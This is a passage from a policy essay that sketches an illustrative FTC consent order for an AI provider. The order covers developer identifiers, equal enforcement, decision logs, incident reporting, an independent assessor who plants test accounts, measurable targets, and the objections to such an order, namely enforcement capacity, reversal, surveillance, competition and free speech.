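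Since developers assign the codes, the provider would also have to look for signs of cheating. A developer that claims 5,000 subscribers but sends 200,000 different codes is probably inventing them or reselling access. The provider would have to suspend developers who did this deliberately.

#### 3. The same enforcement for every customer

Facebook's 2019 order already bans leniency in return for money. The illustrative order would make such leniency easier to detect. Staff who decide on penalties would not see how much a customer spends, and the provider would record the amount separately for the assessor.

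The assessor would then compare how long the provider took to act on violations of similar severity. If the provider took two days for most customers and twelve for the hundred largest, it would have to explain the difference. It might have blocked individual end users first because cutting off a large business harms more honest users. That could justify the delay, but only if the provider offered small developers the same treatment.

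In principle, the clause would also protect the public from a provider's lenient treatment of government customers. But an FTC under the president's influence is unlikely to punish a provider for being too lenient with a federal agency.

#### 4. Two kinds of log

The provider would keep a log of requests and responses for 30 days. Business customers could store their own logs, as some already do, if the assessor could obtain samples. The provider would delete a flagged conversation as soon as a reviewer cleared it.

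A decision log would record when a classifier or an outsider raised an alarm, who reviewed it, what they decided and when the provider acted, but it would contain no conversations. The provider would keep the log for five years. Ferguson has said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need records of who authorised a task and what limits applied. If Facebook had kept a decision log, the FTC could have seen how it treated its big advertisers without having to work this out from internal documents.

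#### 5. Incident reports

The 2019 order requires Facebook to report misuse within 30 days of confirming it. The illustrative order would count from the first credible warning, so that a provider could not delay its report by investigating slowly. The provider would have three days to report misuse that threatened lives or essential services, and 30 days to report other cases affecting 500 or more people.

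According to Curi, the federal government has already responded to Anthropic's use of government systems by announcing a mandate for AI companies to report and fix incidents immediately. The consent order would also cover fraud and other harms that customers commit, and would require the provider to warn the victims it could identify or ask the developer to do so. The 25,000 people who talked to the dating profiles might then have learned that the profiles were fake.

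#### 6. An assessor who can see the traffic

PwC failed to expose Facebook's weak controls partly because it relied on what managers told it. Guidehouse had better data but could not inspect Meta's internal systems, and Imana and colleagues recommended adding test advertisements to such reviews. The AI provider's assessor would be able to inspect internal systems and run its own tests. The provider would pay the assessor, but the FTC would choose it, and the assessor could speak to the agency without the provider's permission.

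Random samples would help the assessor judge whether staff handled alarms properly. They would be nearly useless for finding misuse that the provider had missed. In the earlier invented example, the classifier overlooked 100 malicious accounts among about 10 million, so a random sample of 10,000 accounts would contain, on average:

10,000 × (100 ÷ 10,000,000) = 0.1 malicious accounts

The assessor would therefore plant its own test cases. It might open 400 accounts under various names and use them to write scam letters that it never sent. If the provider caught 300 of the accounts, its detection rate for that kind of fraud would be 75%, give or take about four percentage points. The rate would apply only to the tricks the assessor had imitated, so the tests would need to change often and draw on recent real cases.

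#### 7. Measured targets

Each target needs a second rule to prevent the provider from meeting it in a way that defeats its purpose.

| Measure | Illustrative target | Rule against gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Planted fraud accounts stopped within 24 hours | 80% | The assessor keeps the tests secret and changes them |
| Planted honest accounts suspended by mistake | Under 1% | They include security researchers and people writing real bank letters |
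| Outside reports of misuse answered within two days | 90% | The assessor reopens a sample to check the answers |
| Requests from consumer apps that carry a valid identifier | 95% | The target counts requests, not developers |

The limit on mistaken suspensions matters as much as the detection target, because a provider could catch every planted fraudster by suspending every developer whose requests mention a bank. The identifier target counts requests rather than developers, for the reason Imana and colleagues gave about large advertisements. Otherwise, a provider with 1,000 developers could exempt the 50 largest, who might send most of the traffic, and still meet the target.

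Response-time targets have become more common. In August 2026, Meta agreed to answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, under a proposed settlement described in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meeting that target wouldn't ensure that the responses were good.

The order should also say exactly what counts as a violation. If it required the provider to close each account within a day of confirming fraud, and the provider knowingly left 2,000 open, the maximum penalty would be:

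2,000 × $53,088 ≈ $106 million

Under vaguer wording, a court might count the whole lapse as one violation. A provider would therefore resist the stricter wording, and the FTC might have to give up something else to get it.

### Would it survive the objections?

#### Too few people to enforce it

Broadband Breakfast reported that only two of the FTC's five seats were filled when the agency dropped the Rytr order. The FTC brought no charge against Facebook for six years, and it might not do better with an AI company whose products change every few months.

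Numerical targets would make the FTC's job easier. It would have to show, for example, that a provider stopped 60% of the planted accounts when the target was 80%, rather than persuade a judge that an entire safety programme was unreasonable. Publishing the results would also let journalists, competitors and consumer groups see when a provider fell short. The Justice Department had posted five of Guidehouse's reports on its website by the end of 2024, according to its page on the case, whereas Gray had to work from heavily redacted assessments of Facebook.

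Somebody at the FTC would still have to act on a missed target, and nothing in an order can guarantee that.

#### A new administration could cancel it

The FTC can reopen an order whenever it decides the public interest requires doing so. It normally has to explain its reasons and give the company 30 days to answer. But Rytr wanted to be free of its order, so it waived that procedure, and most companies in its position would do the same. The people an order protects have no similar right to argue for keeping it.

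A court order would be harder to undo, because a judge would have to approve any change. A settlement with many states would also be harder to undo. Attorneys general from both parties joined the August agreement with Meta, and no single election could replace them all. The White House has tried to limit state regulation of AI, including through an executive order in December 2025. JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* discusses that order under the heading of federal preemption. Suits under ordinary consumer protection laws should be harder to block than AI-specific laws.

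An administration could also enforce an order too eagerly. The government tried to cut off Anthropic's business after the company refused its military terms. If Anthropic had been under a consent order, officials could also have threatened penalties for minor lapses. Precise targets and a judge's supervision would limit this pressure but not remove it.

#### It would require surveillance

Under the illustrative order, a provider could not stop keeping traffic logs just because its customers disliked them. The assessor would also read some private conversations. If it read 5,000 out of a billion each quarter, any given conversation would have a 1 in 200,000 chance of being read. But some conversations contain medical records or legal advice, and a leak of even a few could do serious harm.

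The order could require the provider to remove names before the assessor sees any data, exclude legally privileged material, and let the assessor give the FTC only totals and anonymised examples. As much of the testing as possible should use planted accounts, because they intrude on nobody's privacy. These protections make the order defensible for fraud and more serious crimes, but they would not justify reading people's conversations to find minor breaches, such as a homework chatbot writing a pupil's essay.

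#### It would protect the biggest companies

Walker reported that Ferguson has accused leading AI firms of frightening the public to get a regulatory "moat" that keeps smaller competitors out. The accusation applies better to general licensing rules than to a consent order, which binds only the company that signed it. In the short run, the order would help that company's rivals, including any willing to take the customers it rejected.

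Small developers could still bear the cost. Meta's advertisers ended up paying more for each person they reached, and an AI provider could similarly charge developers for identity checks or drop those that were expensive to supervise. The illustrative order therefore bases its checks on what a model can do rather than on the customer's size, so a two-person firm using an ordinary model would have little to prove.

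Another criticism is that such orders do not change the company's incentives. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) argued that Meta would still depend on advertising and therefore on holding young people's attention. Similarly, an AI provider under this order would still earn more when customers used its models more. The penalties would have to be large and likely enough to outweigh this incentive.

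#### It would restrict speech

In his Rytr dissent, Ferguson warned that the First Amendment limits the government's power to regulate "the inputs of speech", especially general-purpose AI tools. A government that could dictate what a writing tool may produce could suppress political argument as well as fake reviews. Users have not agreed to the restrictions that a provider accepts in a consent order.

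The safest order would enforce only the provider's own promises. That would give the provider a reason to promise less, much as Facebook removed a warning about sharing data with friends' apps but kept sharing it. If the provider deleted its rule against fraud, the order would no longer cover fraud.

As a compromise, the order could set a short list of harms that the provider must always act against, such as fraud, stolen passwords and child sexual abuse material. The First Amendment does not protect fraud, so a court would be more likely to accept such a list than a ban on misinformation or political campaigning. The provider could still write and change its own rules on everything else.
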